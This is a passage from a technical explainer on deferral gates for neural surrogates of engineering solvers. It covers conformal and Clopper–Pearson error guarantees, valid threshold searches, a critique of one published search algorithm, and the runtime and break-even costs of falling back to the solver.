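The constants λ, μ and β are 0.5, 0.01 and 16 for every dataset, and b is 0.3 times the standard deviation of the quantity of interest in the training data. If the engineer's peak stresses had a standard deviation of 40 MPa, b would be 12 MPa. In the width loss, a bracket predicted exactly at the limit would then have a weight of 17, one predicted 12 MPa away a weight of 10.7, and one predicted 36 MPa away a weight of 1.2.

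The factor q̃ replaces the conformal multiplier q during training, because q is unknown until calibration. It is the 90th percentile of the scaled errors in each small batch of training cases. Without q̃, training could reduce the loss by shrinking every σ(x), but the final bounds would be no narrower because calibration would raise q to compensate. Since halving every σ(x) doubles q̃, it leaves the width loss unchanged. That loss falls only if training shifts width to where it matters or reduces the errors. The scale loss, the average of σ(x) + 1/σ(x), keeps σ(x) from drifting to extreme values.

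Because the weight w(x) depends on the surrogate's own prediction, training could also lower the loss by pushing a prediction from 245 MPa down to 225 MPa, away from the limit, without making it more accurate. Tan and colleagues prevent this with a *stop-gradient*, which makes the training algorithm treat w(x) as a constant when adjusting the surrogate. After training, they freeze everything and calibrate on held-out cases as usual.

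The tests used six datasets and 90% coverage, with the limit at the 70th percentile of the training data, and the results are averages over five training runs. "Wrong without a gate" is the share of test cases where the threshold-aware surrogate gave the wrong verdict, with no cases deferred to the solver.

| Dataset | Quantity of interest | Cases | Deferred, constant width | Deferred, threshold-aware | Wrong and accepted, threshold-aware | Wrong without a gate |
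|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitNet | High percentile of wiring congestion on a chip | 3,456 | 46.4% | 11.6% | 0.44% | 2.4% |
| AirfRANS | Lift of a wing section | 1,000 | 19.8% | 7.4% | 0.40% | 2.2% |
| Darcy | High percentile of pressure in a steady flow | 10,000 | 14.8% | 12.7% | 0.06% | 1.5% |
| Beams | Logarithm of peak stress | 2,000 | 9.4% | 5.7% | 0.60% | 2.9% |
| AhmedML | Drag of a simplified car body | 498 | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.38% | 9.7% |
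| ShapeNet-Car | Drag of a car | 888 | 46.4% | 34.7% | 0.56% | 8.2% |

Deferrals fell on all six datasets, by 14% to 75%. Part of this reduction came from accepting more wrong verdicts, though their rate stayed far below the 10% that the guarantee allows. The rate rose from 0.20% with a constant width to 0.60% on Beams, and from 0.20% to 0.40% on AirfRANS. With only 200 test cases, 0.40% on AirfRANS is less than one wing section per training run, so these differences are uncertain.

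The trained widths are poor error bars for any other purpose. On Darcy, σ(x) tended to be larger where the surrogate's error was smaller, with a rank correlation of −0.31. In the cases farthest from the limit, 65% to 80% of the intervals did not contain the solver's value, though none of these misses caused a wrong verdict. An engineer who wants to use the stress value, for example to calculate fatigue life, needs a separate bound. She also has to choose the limit before training, because the widths suit only that limit.

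### How much came from a better surrogate

The loss changes the surrogate as well as the widths, since q̃ depends on the surrogate's errors. To separate the two effects, Tan and colleagues ran a control, freezing the surrogate after the first stage and training only σ(x). The table gives the frozen surrogate's deferral rates with a constant width, with widths trained without extra weight on cases near the limit (β = 0), and with the full threshold-aware method.

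| Dataset | Constant width | Trained widths, β = 0 | Threshold-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitNet | 46.4% | 44.9% | 43.0% |
| AirfRANS | 21.3% | 18.2% | 15.2% |
| Darcy | 14.8% | 15.1% | 12.8% |
| Beams | 9.3% | 7.5% | 6.1% |
| AhmedML | 33.1% | 33.5% | 33.1% |
| ShapeNet-Car | 45.3% | 45.3% | 43.9% |

The full method's largest gain was on CircuitNet, where it removed 34.8 percentage points of deferrals. Changing the widths alone removed 3.4 points, about a tenth as many. Most of the gain therefore came from a better surrogate, whose average error in the quantity of interest fell from 0.0082 to 0.0024. The widths account for about half the gain on AirfRANS and nearly all of it on Beams, where the surrogate became no more accurate. They made little or no difference on the two car datasets.

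The width loss improved the surrogate on CircuitNet because it penalises errors in the congestion map's 95th percentile, which alone determines the verdict, while the ordinary training loss covers the whole map. When Tan and colleagues added a direct penalty for errors in the quantity that determines the verdict to the surrogate with constant widths, its deferrals fell from 46.4% to 18.5% on CircuitNet and from 19.8% to 11.9% on AirfRANS. Trained widths with β = 0 and the same penalty gave deferral rates of 12.2% and 8.5%, close to the 11.6% and 7.4% of the threshold-aware method without the penalty.

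An engineer whose surrogate predicts a whole field should therefore first train it to predict her quantity of interest accurately, which is simple and keeps the intervals meaningful for other uses. Training the widths around the limit is a further refinement whose benefit varies. When Tan and colleagues recalibrated the trained models at coverage levels from 70% to 98%, the threshold-aware version and the β = 0 version each did better at some levels. An ordinary ensemble of five networks did better than both on Darcy, where it deferred 8.3% of cases and accepted no wrong verdicts. On AirfRANS it deferred 28%, more than the constant width did.

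### Deferrals compared with wrong verdicts

An ideal gate would defer only the cases where the surrogate's verdict is wrong. No real gate can do this, but the comparison indicates how many solver runs confirm verdicts that were already right. Of the 864 layouts in the CircuitNet test set, the constant-width gate sent about 400 to the solver, while its surrogate had the wrong verdict on about 70. The threshold-aware gate sent about 100, while its surrogate had the wrong verdict on about 21, and it accepted about 4 of those. With both gates, about one deferred layout in six needed the solver. The proportion was highest on Beams, at two in five, and lowest on Darcy, at about one in nine.

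Tan and colleagues guaranteed that at most 10% of verdicts would be wrong. The last column of their first results table shows that the threshold-aware surrogates would have stayed below 10% on all six datasets even if every prediction had been accepted. The gate did reduce the wrong verdicts further, for example from 2.4% to 0.44% on CircuitNet.

An engineer has to set α below the share of verdicts that the surrogate already gets wrong, or the guarantee will be no better than using the surrogate alone. She can estimate that share from her calibration runs. If it is 3%, α = 0.05 is too high and α = 0.01 is a reasonable choice. Her 199 runs are enough for α = 0.01, but the bound is then the 198th smallest score instead of the 190th. If that score is 25 MPa, she has to run the solver for every bracket predicted between 225 and 275 MPa.

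## Controlling errors among the accepted cases

With 95% coverage, both the width rule and the limit rule accept a bad design in at most 5% of all cases on average. A bad design is one whose error exceeds the engineer's tolerance or, in screening, one that gets the wrong verdict. The 5% is a share of all cases, including deferred ones, so the error rate among accepted cases can be several times 5%.

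### How high the rate can go

Under both rules, P(bad and accepted) is at most α. Dividing by the probability of acceptance gives

P(bad | accepted) = P(bad and accepted) / P(accepted) ≤ α / P(accepted)

Suppose an engineer screens 1,000 designs at α = 0.05 and the gate accepts 250 of them. About 50 intervals will miss the solver's value. If all 50 belong to accepted designs, the error rate among accepted designs is 20%. If the gate accepts only 5% of designs, the bound on that rate is 100% and guarantees nothing.

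The actual error rate among accepted cases is often much lower than the bound. On the simplified car bodies in AhmedML, the threshold-aware gate of Tan and colleagues accepted 74.3% of cases, and 2.38% of all cases were both accepted and wrong, so 3.2% of the accepted cases were wrong, against a bound of 13.5%.

Selection can also raise the error rate among accepted cases, as when a width rule accepts designs whose σ(x) is too small. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, describe an example from drug discovery, where chemists would keep only the compounds that the prediction sets mark as active. The sets had a nominal miss rate of 1%, but more than 30% of those that marked a compound as active were wrong.

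### Bounding the rate for a fixed gate

The engineer can measure the accepted-case error rate directly. Suppose she decides, before looking at the calibration errors, to accept designs with σ(x) of at most 4. Of her 199 calibration designs, 120 meet this threshold, and the surrogate's error exceeds 10 MPa on 2 of them. The observed rate is 1.7%, but the true rate may be higher.

The *Clopper–Pearson upper bound* allows for luck. If the gate accepts m calibration cases and k of them are bad, the bound is the value of p that solves

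P(Binomial(m, p) ≤ k) = δ

Here Binomial(m, p) is the number of bad cases among m independent cases that each have probability p of being bad. The user chooses δ, the probability that the bound is too low. With δ = 0.10, 2 bad cases out of 120 give a bound of 4.4%, so she can claim with 90% confidence that at most 5% of accepted designs are bad. With 3 bad cases the bound would be 5.5%, and the gate would not meet her 5% target.

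When no accepted case is bad, the equation becomes (1 − p)^m = δ, so p = 1 − δ^(1/m). With 0 bad cases among 300 accepted and δ = 0.1, the bound is 1 − 0.1^(1/300), or 0.76%.

This calculation requires independent calibration cases, a slightly stronger condition than exchangeability, but no interval and no assumption about how good the gate is. The 90% refers to calibration sets, so about one set in ten may give a bound that is too low, and the engineer won't know whether hers is one of them.

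The table gives the smallest number of accepted calibration cases that can meet a target at 90% confidence.

| Target for the accepted-case error rate | No bad cases | 1 bad case | 2 bad cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 18 | 25 |
| 10% | 22 | 38 | 52 |
| 5% | 45 | 77 | 105 |
| 1% | 230 | 388 | 531 |

Only accepted cases count towards these numbers. If the gate accepts a quarter of designs, the engineer needs about 180 solver runs to get 45 accepted ones. Her 199 runs are too few to show that the failure rate meets a 1% target, even if she accepts every design and none is bad. Showing that the rate is much lower than 1% would take thousands of runs.

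### Testing thresholds from strict to loose

She would rather not guess the threshold of 4, because a looser one might also meet her target and save more solver runs. Computing the bound for every possible threshold and keeping the loosest one that passes would be unreliable, though. A threshold with a true error rate just above the target can have nearly a 10% chance of passing by luck, and testing many thresholds makes it more likely that at least one of them does.

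*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids this. The engineer lists the thresholds from strictest to loosest before she looks at any calibration errors. She then tests them in that order, stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed.

The procedure can select a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the target only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test. This happens with probability at most δ, so the procedure fails with probability at most δ, however long the list is.

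Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) built a general method on this idea in *Learn then Test*. For each setting, they test the hypothesis that its error rate is too high, and they use the calibration data to reject as many of these hypotheses as they safely can. The proof does not require the error rate to rise steadily as the threshold loosens. Testing the settings in a poor order may make the procedure stop early and defer too many cases, but the guarantee still holds.

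The search cannot simply start at the loosest threshold and accept the first one that passes. It would continue after each failure, so a mistaken pass at any threshold that is too loose could lead to a wrong choice, rather than only a mistaken pass on one particular test.

### A published algorithm that searches from the loose end

*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) uses Clopper–Pearson bounds to decide when a surrogate can replace a model that needs more compute. In the main experiments, the surrogate is a single decision tree, and a random forest of 1,500 trees takes the place of the engineer's solver. A case is bad if the surrogate's error exceeds the forest's by more than a tolerance. The gate is a simple classifier that uses only the input, so it routes each case before either model runs.

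Algorithm 1 in Uddin and colleagues' paper sorts the gate's scores on the calibration cases and starts with the lowest threshold, which accepts every case. It raises the threshold until the Clopper–Pearson bound is at most the target, then returns that threshold. They are wrong to argue that this is fixed-sequence testing and therefore needs no correction for the number of thresholds. Fixed-sequence testing stops at the first failure, but their algorithm continues past every failure until a threshold passes. The two are easy to confuse because *Learn then Test* describes fixed-sequence testing as stopping at the first "acceptance", which there means accepting the hypothesis that the threshold is unsafe.

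An uninformative gate shows the size of the problem. Suppose the gate's scores are random, 300 calibration cases are available, the target is 20%, δ is 0.10, and the true bad rate is just above 20% at every threshold. Any pass is then an error. Consider only two of the tests:

- With all 300 cases accepted, the bound passes if at most 50 are bad, which happens about 8.3% of the time.
- With only the 11 highest-scoring cases accepted, it passes if none is bad, which happens about 8.6% of the time.

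Both tests pass in about 1.2% of calibration sets, so at least one passes in about 16%. Adding tests at the top 18, 25 and 32 cases raises the chance that at least one passes to about 24%, and the algorithm can run up to 300 tests. If it instead started with the top 11 cases and stopped at the first failed test, it would go wrong at most 8.6% of the time.

The gates in these experiments were not much better than random at ranking cases. At tolerances of zero and above, the median AUC, which is the probability that a gate scores a random good case above a random bad one, was between 0.54 and 0.59. Guessing would give 0.5.

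Uddin and colleagues checked their guarantee on 35 datasets at six tolerances, 210 combinations in all. At a 20% target, the measured bad rate exceeded the target in 8 of the 66 combinations where the algorithm accepted anything, or 12%. At a 10% target, it did so in 7 of 34, or 21%. We cannot tell from these figures whether the algorithm is valid, because a valid procedure may fail in up to 10% of all combinations, including those where it accepts nothing, and 7 of 210 is well below that. The test sets were also small enough for a measured rate to exceed the target by chance.

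### What the gate has to achieve

The feasibility condition in the same paper does not depend on the search order. Let π be the share of all cases that are good. A threshold with an accepted-case error rate of at most α exists only if, at some threshold,

(share of good cases accepted) / (share of bad cases accepted) ≥ (1 − π)(1 − α) / (πα)

This follows from writing the accepted-case error rate as the number of bad cases accepted divided by the number of all cases accepted. If the engineer's surrogate is within tolerance on 90% of designs and her target is 5%, the right-hand side is 2.1, so her gate must accept good designs at a rate at least 2.1 times the rate for bad ones. With a surrogate that is good on only 16% of cases and a 20% target, the ratio has to be at least 21. No gate in the experiments came close, and the algorithm accepted nothing.

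The condition has to hold at only one threshold, so a gate with a poor AUC can still pick out a small group of safe cases. With a 20% target and a tolerance of 0.5, 34% of all cases were bad, and the algorithm accepted 24% of cases on average. With a tolerance of 2.0, it accepted 66%, but only 18% of all cases were bad, so accepting every case would have met the target on average.

Uddin and colleagues also tried the interval approach, using a model that predicts how much worse the surrogate will be and a conformal upper bound on that prediction. Their rule accepted cases whose bound was within the tolerance, much as the width rule does. With a 20% target, the error rate among accepted cases was too high in 56% of the combinations where the rule accepted anything. A more flexible prediction model raised this to 72%. They attribute the failures to the rule favouring cases where the prediction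 model is overconfident. Despite the doubt about Algorithm 1, this is good evidence against relying on marginal coverage for accepted cases.

### Valid searches with few calibration cases

Reversing the order fixes the validity problem, but the strictest threshold may accept so few calibration cases that no bound can pass. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) describes a gate that suppresses hospital alarms. The strictest threshold suppressed no calibration events in 15 of 18 runs. The bound for an empty set is 100%, so the walk stopped at its first step in those runs. An earlier version of the method found no usable threshold in any of 45 settings.

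*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) starts the walk further along the list, at a threshold that should accept enough calibration cases to pass. Balaji fixes the thresholds from training data and chooses the starting point by simulation. Neither depends on the calibration errors, so the proof still holds. Starting with the bare minimum of accepted cases works badly, because a single bad case ends the walk.

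He tested this on a gate that accepts or rejects language models' answers to school math problems, with 67 to 158 calibration problems per model. The target error rate among accepted answers was three quarters of the model's usual rate. Testing up to 20 thresholds, with δ divided among them, accepted 5% of answers on average, while the new walk accepted 16%. No tighter bound of the same kind exists for this count, so the gain must come from a better search.

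Balaji also points out that a calibration set for which a method finds no passing threshold counts as a success, because accepting nothing produces no errors. If a method finds a threshold with probability P, the guarantee therefore ensures only that a threshold it finds is wrong with probability at most δ/P. In one simulation, the standard method found a threshold in 0.5% of calibration sets, and 52% of those thresholds had error rates above the target, most only slightly. An engineer whose calibration set barely supports her target should therefore simulate how often the search would find a threshold before she trusts one it finds.

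Dividing δ among the tests, known as the *Bonferroni correction*, is the simplest valid alternative. The tests can run in any order, and the user can keep the loosest threshold that passes. *ShiftGuard* (2026) does this for a preset family of thresholds and uses the passing one that accepts the most cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, reduce the number of tests with a binary search. The search loosens the threshold after a pass and tightens it after a failure, so m calibration cases need only about log₂(m) tests. Each later test depends on earlier results, which they don't address in their proof sketch. Dividing δ is still valid if the true error rate falls as the threshold tightens, because then only one path through the search can lead to a wrong pass.

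They applied the search to a network that classified small photographs with about 93.5% accuracy. With about 5,000 calibration images, a 1% target and δ = 0.001, the gate accepted 78.6% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of them. The correction has a larger effect when the calibration set is small. For the engineer's 199 runs, the search takes 8 tests at δ = 0.0125 each, so a 5% target needs 86 accepted designs with no bad ones, compared with 45 for a single test at δ = 0.1.

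She can also avoid repeated tests by choosing the threshold on one part of her runs and testing it once on the rest, at the full δ. *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* (2026) proves this for simulator runs. She can then choose the threshold as informally as she likes, but she needs separate runs to do so.

*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) uses the strict-to-loose walk with a numerical solver. Grid operators need to know whether losing any single transmission line would overload another. The solver computes the power flow after a given outage, and a fast linear estimate ranks the possible outages by danger. For each operating state, the method solves a random sample of outages and uses the results to find how many of the lowest-ranked outages it can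 skip.

Manoharan rejected the rule of choosing the loosest threshold that passes, because it would not account for the number of tests. On three test grids with up to 1,354 nodes, the method cut solver runs by 29% to 75% at a 15% target and 90% confidence. At most 1.2% of the outages it skipped caused overloads.

The certified rate in this method covers the whole skippable group, including the sampled outages that the solver has checked. If the target is α and the sample is a fraction f of the group, the rate among the unchecked outages can be as high as α/(1 − f), which is 18.75% for a 15% target and f = 0.2. The same problem arises when an engineer draws calibration cases from a fixed batch of designs and then accepts the surrogate's predictions only for the rest.

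### Guarantees on the average error rate

Clopper–Pearson bounds hold with a stated confidence for one calibration set. Conformal methods usually control the average error over calibration sets, which takes fewer runs but gives an individual user less protection.

*Conformal risk control* extends conformal prediction from interval misses to other losses, as Angelopoulos (2026) explains in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*. Applied to the total rate of bad accepted designs, it lets the engineer loosen her gate while

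(number of bad accepted calibration cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 199 calibration runs and α = 0.05, an engineer can use a gate that accepts up to 9 bad cases. On average, at most 5% of all designs will then be both accepted and bad. If she accepts a quarter of designs, up to 20% of the accepted ones could be bad. The method requires a loss that never increases as the gate tightens. The share of all designs that are both accepted and bad meets this requirement, but the error rate among accepted cases does not. For example, if a gate accepts 20 cases, 1 of them bad, and a stricter gate drops 10 of the good ones, the error rate among accepted cases rises from 5% to 10%.

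For such losses the original guarantee can fail arbitrarily badly. Angelopoulos instead picks the loosest threshold whose observed accepted-case error rate is at most α, and adds a correction for how unstable that choice is. The correction is

2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

where K is the largest number of ranks by which the threshold moves when one case is left out. A gate that ranks cases well gives a small K. If the bad rate stays near α at every threshold, as with the random gate above, the choice can jump a long way. For the engineer, an average K of 5 would add 4.75 percentage points to a 5% target. In a related analysis, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, find that the excess error is of the order of √(log(m)/n) for m candidate thresholds. For 21 thresholds and 199 runs this is about 12 percentage points, before any constant factor.

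*Conformal selection* compares each new case with only the bad calibration cases, and accepts it if few of them have a gate score at least as high. It controls the expected share of bad cases among those accepted from a batch. Balaji shows that the method must accept either nothing or at least a fraction 1/(α(n₀ + 1)) of the batch, where α is the target share and n₀ is the number of bad calibration cases. With 10 bad cases and a 5% target, this fraction is 182%, so the method can never accept anything. A more accurate surrogate makes this worse because it leaves fewer bad calibration cases.

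The method of Jin and Ren keeps the intervals but recalibrates them for the selected cases. For each selected case, it finds the calibration cases that the rule would also have selected in its place, and ranks only their scores. With the fixed gate σ(x) ≤ 4, these are the 120 accepted calibration designs. The engineer takes the 115th smallest of their 120 scores instead of the 190th of 199, and the new interval covers the solver's value for at least 95% of accepted designs. The method also handles selection by interval width, or by whether a bound lies beyond a limit.

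The recalibrated interval may be wider than the one that got the design accepted. If a bracket passes with a bound of ±9 MPa and recalibration widens this to ±13 MPa, the engineer has a valid interval but not the 10 MPa accuracy she wanted. She can defer that bracket too, but this is a further selection, which the 95% coverage guarantee does not account for. Counting the accepted calibration cases with errors above 10 MPa avoids this problem, provided she sets the acceptance threshold in advance or searches for it in a valid order.

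## What the fallback costs

A gate saves time only on the cases it accepts. The engineer still runs the solver on every deferred bracket, and the total time also includes the gate itself and the 1,199 solver runs she made before the surrogate could predict anything.

### The speed-up with a gate

In *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, Thümmler and Kuroda (2026) calculate the time saved from four numbers. Let f be the share of the total runtime that the surrogate could replace, d the deferral rate, and r and g the times for one surrogate prediction and one gate decision, both as fractions of the time for one solver run.

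The gate examines every case. The solver then runs on a fraction d of them and the surrogate on the rest, so the average cost per case, in solver runs, is

g + d + (1 − d)r

Scale the original runtime to 1. The part that the surrogate cannot replace still takes 1 − f, and the other part now takes f times the cost above. The speed-up S is the old runtime divided by the new one:

S = 1 / (1 − f[1 − (g + d + (1 − d)r)])

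The gate saves time only if the expression in square brackets is positive. Setting it to zero and solving for d gives the break-even deferral rate:

d = (1 − g − r) / (1 − r)

The share f has dropped out, so it affects how much time the gate saves or wastes, but not whether it saves time. If g is larger than 1 − r, the gate wastes time even when it defers nothing.

For the brackets, the solver takes an hour and the surrogate and gate take milliseconds, so r and g are practically zero. If the solver accounts for all the runtime, f is 1 and the speedup S is 1/d. At 20% deferral, screening is five times as fast, and a faster surrogate would not help. The threshold-aware gates of Tan and colleagues could give a speedup of at most about 18 at their lowest deferral rate, 5.7%, and about 3 at their highest, 34.7%.

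If she also spends 15 minutes per design on work that the surrogate cannot replace, f is 0.8 and the speed-up at 20% deferral falls from 5 to 2.8. Even with no deferrals, *Amdahl's law* limits the speed-up to 1/(1 − f), which is 5 here.

The time taken by the gate and surrogate matters when the solver is fast. Suppose a solver run takes 10 ms, a network takes 1 ms, and the gate compares the predictions of five networks. The formula above assumes that deferred cases skip the surrogate, but here all five networks must run before the gate can accept or defer a case. The average time per case, as a fraction of the solver's time, is then g + r + d, and the break-even deferral rate is 1 − g − r. With r = 0.1 and g = 0.4 for the four extra networks, the gate saves time only if it accepts more than half the cases. In Thümmler and Kuroda's test, inside a simulation of a collapsing star, the gate took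 39% as long as a solver call and deferred about 97% of cases, so the gated program ran slower than the original.

Both formulas assume that every solver run takes the same time. If the gate mostly defers designs with sharp corners, which need finer meshes and so take longer to solve, d has to be the deferred designs' share of the time the solver would take on all designs, rather than their share of the number of designs.

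### Recovering the one-off runs

The speed-up formula leaves out the cost of training and calibration. Suppose these cost as much as C solver runs. Screening N designs takes N runs with the solver alone, and C + N[g + d + (1 − d)r] with the gate. The two are equal when

N = C / ((1 − d)(1 − r) − g)

With C = 1,199 one-off solver runs and 20% deferral, the engineer breaks even at 1,199/0.8, or about 1,500 designs. At that point the one-off runs plus 300 deferred ones equal the number she would have made without a surrogate. Screening 10,000 designs takes 3,199 hours of solver time instead of 10,000, a speed-up of 3.1 rather than the 5 she would get without the one-off runs. The calibration set accounts for about 250 of the 1,500 designs needed to break even, and the 600 extra calibration runs that would halve the spread in her coverage would add another 750.

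This calculation treats the one-off runs as pure overhead. If the 1,199 brackets are among the designs she has to screen anyway, those runs aren't extra work, and she saves time from the first accepted design. She also saves time if earlier projects supplied the training runs. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes learned surrogates as easiest to defend when the training data already exist or many tasks share them. Even with reused training runs, she would need new calibration runs, because old designs rarely behave like a random sample of the new ones.

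C also has to include the computing time for training the network. If each solver run takes an hour, a day of training adds the equivalent of only 24 runs, but if the solver is fast, training can make up most of C. Huang and colleagues trained a neural operator to predict flow through a porous medium, which their solver computed in 9 to 437 ms, depending on the grid. Training took about 97% of the one-off computing time. Networks with errors below 1% broke even only after more than 30,000 queries, assuming none were deferred to the solver.

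They also recalculated the savings in the 2020 paper that introduced the Fourier neural operator, now a standard design. The network took 0.005 seconds per case and the solver 2.2 seconds, a ratio of 440. But generating the data and training the network took about 12 hours. Including that time, the paper's 30,000 evaluations took about 12 hours with the network and just over 18 with the solver, a speed-up of 1.5. If a gate had sent a quarter of the cases to the solver, the speed-up would have been about 1.1. Above 34%, using the solver alone would have been faster.

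### What stricter settings cost

A lower α widens the bound and sends more designs to the solver. To estimate how many more under the limit rule, suppose the limit is still 250 MPa and the engineer's predicted stresses follow a normal distribution with a mean of 226 MPa and a standard deviation of 40 MPa. Her bound is still 12 MPa at α = 0.05 and 25 MPa at α = 0.01, and we assume it is 9 MPa at α = 0.10.

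| α | Bound | Deferred | Break-even number of designs | Solver hours for 10,000 designs | Wrong verdicts allowed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9 MPa | 15% | 1,400 | 2,700 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 12 MPa | 20% | 1,500 | 3,200 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 25 MPa | 40% | 2,000 | 5,200 | 100 |

Reducing α from 0.05 to 0.01 adds 2,000 hours, mainly because a few calibration designs have very large errors. It also lowers the guaranteed limit on wrong verdicts by 400, although the actual number probably falls by less.

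Under the width rule, she accepts a design if q × σ(x) is at most ε, so the deferral rate depends only on the ratio ε/q. Halving the tolerance from 10 to 5 MPa lowers the largest acceptable σ(x) from 4.2 to 2.1 MPa, and so does lowering α until q doubles from 2.4 to 4.8. If this raises her deferral rate from 40% to 80%, the speed-up before counting one-off work falls from 2.5 to 1.25, and the break-even point rises from 2,000 to 6,000 designs.

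Training a better surrogate can offset a stricter setting. For 10,000 designs, another 1,000 training runs are worthwhile if they lower the deferral rate by more than 10 percentage points. The gains shrink as the training set grows. In the porous-medium test, going from 250 to 500 training runs cut the error from about 2% to about 1%, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 cut it only from 0.58–0.78% to 0.44–0.60%.

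### Setting the threshold from a budget

Instead of choosing an error target and accepting whatever deferral rate it requires, the engineer could fix the number of solver runs. If she has 10,000 designs and 500 hours of solver time, at one hour per run, she sends the 5% of designs with the largest σ(x) to the solver and accepts the surrogate's predictions for the rest. She then knows the solver time in advance but not the error, which is the reverse of setting an error target.

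In *Hybrid Neural World Models*, Lakshmanan and Chopra (2026) budget the use of the solver by setting a threshold that would send it 25% of the cases in a validation set. Their network predicts the state of a physical system up to 64 time steps ahead in a single pass. To check a prediction, they run the network again in two half steps and compare the difference between the two results with the threshold. An exact solution would be the same either way, so a large difference means that the network is wrong somewhere. A small difference is weaker evidence that the prediction is right, because both results can contain the same error.

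Without any fallback, the network was 72 times as fast as the solver on a chemical reaction that spreads in waves, and 26 times as fast on a gas flow with shocks. Both figures are for 64 steps on the same processor. With 25% deferral, the speed-up was only about 3. This is close to what the costs predict, since each case needs three network passes and a quarter of the cases need the solver:

1 / (3/72 + 0.25) = 3.4 and 1 / (3/26 + 0.25) = 2.7

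On these two systems and a third, a ball bouncing inside a box, the fallback reduced the average error by 43% to 52%. Deferring a random quarter of the cases to the solver would have reduced it by 25%, because the solver's answer is treated as exact. The signal therefore accounts for the remaining 18 to 27 percentage points.

The signal failed on the ball when gravity and wall bounciness were far outside the training range. Its AUC for identifying the worst quarter of cases 16 steps ahead was 0.44, worse than guessing. Most of the error there came from miscounting wall collisions, which changing the step length does not reliably detect. When Lakshmanan and Chopra retrained the network three times, the average AUC was 0.59 at 16 steps but 0.43 at 32 steps.

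Lakshmanan and Chopra's threshold is set to send 25% of cases to the solver, but it does not bound the surrogate's error on the rest. They leave conformal calibration to future work. The share sent to the solver stays near 25% only while new cases resemble the validation set.

An engineer who can run the solver on only 500 of 10,000 designs can still get a guarantee if she has a calibration set. She sets the threshold on σ(x) so that the gate defers 500 designs, which she can do without running the solver, and then calculates the Clopper–Pearson bound for that fixed gate. If the gate accepts 189 of her 199 calibration designs and 6 of those 189 are bad, she can claim with 90% confidence that at most 5.5% of accepted designs are bad. If that is too many, she needs more solver runs or a better surrogate.

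### Choosing a fair solver for the comparison

These savings depend on which solver the surrogate replaces. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, set two rules for a fair comparison. The solver and the learned model must have either equal accuracy or equal runtime, and the solver must be an efficient one for the problem. Without the first rule, a rough surrogate could be compared with a very accurate solver run and credited with a speedup that the solver could have achieved on a coarser mesh.

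A review found 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations related to fluid flow and compared its speed with that of a standard solver. Of these, 76 claimed that machine learning did better, and 60 of the 76 (79%) broke at least one of the review's rules for a fair comparison. When the reviewers were unsure about an article, they counted it as fair. They then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers. In nine, the stronger solver was at least 100 times as fast as the original one, and in seven it beat the learned model. The reviewers mostly chose highly cited papers on simple one- and two-dimensional problems for these ten, so the seven-in-ten result may not hold for the whole literature.

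By the first rule, the speed-ups of 26 and 72 in *Hybrid Neural World Models* are also too favourable, because Lakshmanan and Chopra did not match the network and the solver for accuracy when they timed the network against the solver that generated its training data.

Applying the rule to the brackets changes the result considerably. Suppose a coarser mesh takes six minutes per design instead of an hour, and its stresses are as close to the fine-mesh values as the surrogate's are. The engineer can calibrate the coarse solver on the same 199 fine runs, because the rank argument does not depend on how a prediction was made. With 20% of designs going to the fine solver, the costs in hours are

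surrogate: 1,199 + 0.2N

coarse solver: 199 + 0.1N + 0.2N

The surrogate wins only above 10,000 designs, compared with 1,500 when the fine solver was the only alternative.

Later studies with matched solvers have found that the break-even point varies widely with the problem. Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026), in *Breakeven complexity*, ran solvers and networks on the same type of GPU and compared each network with the fastest solver setting that was as accurate. Networks needed tens to hundreds of thousands of queries to break even on most of the simple flows and patterns in periodic domains, but typically a few thousand on flows past several obstacles. Coarsening the mesh sped up the solver with little loss of accuracy on the simple problems, but quickly made it inaccurate on the obstacle flows. The break-even number also fell when Zhang and colleagues made a problem harder by adding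 dimensions, simulating for longer or increasing the Reynolds number, which makes the flow more complex. However, the networks' errors rose too, so a gate would have to defer more cases to the solver.

A finer grid affects the break-even number differently from a harder problem. In the porous-medium test, refining the grid from 64 × 64 to 512 × 512 points raised the number from about 30,000 to about 900,000 for a network trained on 1,000 runs. The network became slower on the finer grid, but its error depended mainly on the amount of training data, so a solver on a coarse grid could still match its accuracy.

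The per-query times in *Solver-as-Teacher* (2026) also depend on how much work the solver has to do. On one GPU, a light solver was up to 36 times as fast as the quickest surrogate. The surrogate was about three times as fast as the solver when the solver needed many small time steps on a fine three-dimensional grid. Huang and Stuart attribute the surrogates' advantage to skipping work, such as computing thousands of time steps, or a whole flow when the user needs only the pressure on a surface.

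None of these studies repeats McGreivy and Hakim's survey on newer papers. *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (2026) covers the computer-aided design of material layouts, and its share of weak baselines is not comparable with the 79% because the field, the sampling and the judgements of efficiency all differ. Its method for checking a published speed-up is still useful. The user reruns the original solver on their own machine, replaces it with a better implementation, and then requires equal quality from both methods, recording how much of the speed-up disappears at each step. An engineer can do the same with her own solver before starting 1,000 training runs.

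## What average coverage hides

The 95% behind each bracket the engineer accepts is an average over every kind of bracket. Suppose one design in ten has a slender arm close to buckling, which means that it is about to bow sideways under the load. Near that point, peak stress climbs steeply with small changes in thickness, and the surrogate follows it badly. Her ±12 MPa interval might then contain the solver's value for 98% of the ordinary designs but only 68% of the near-buckling ones, and the average would still be

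0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%

The 95% is the marginal coverage, and the 98% and 68% are conditional coverages.

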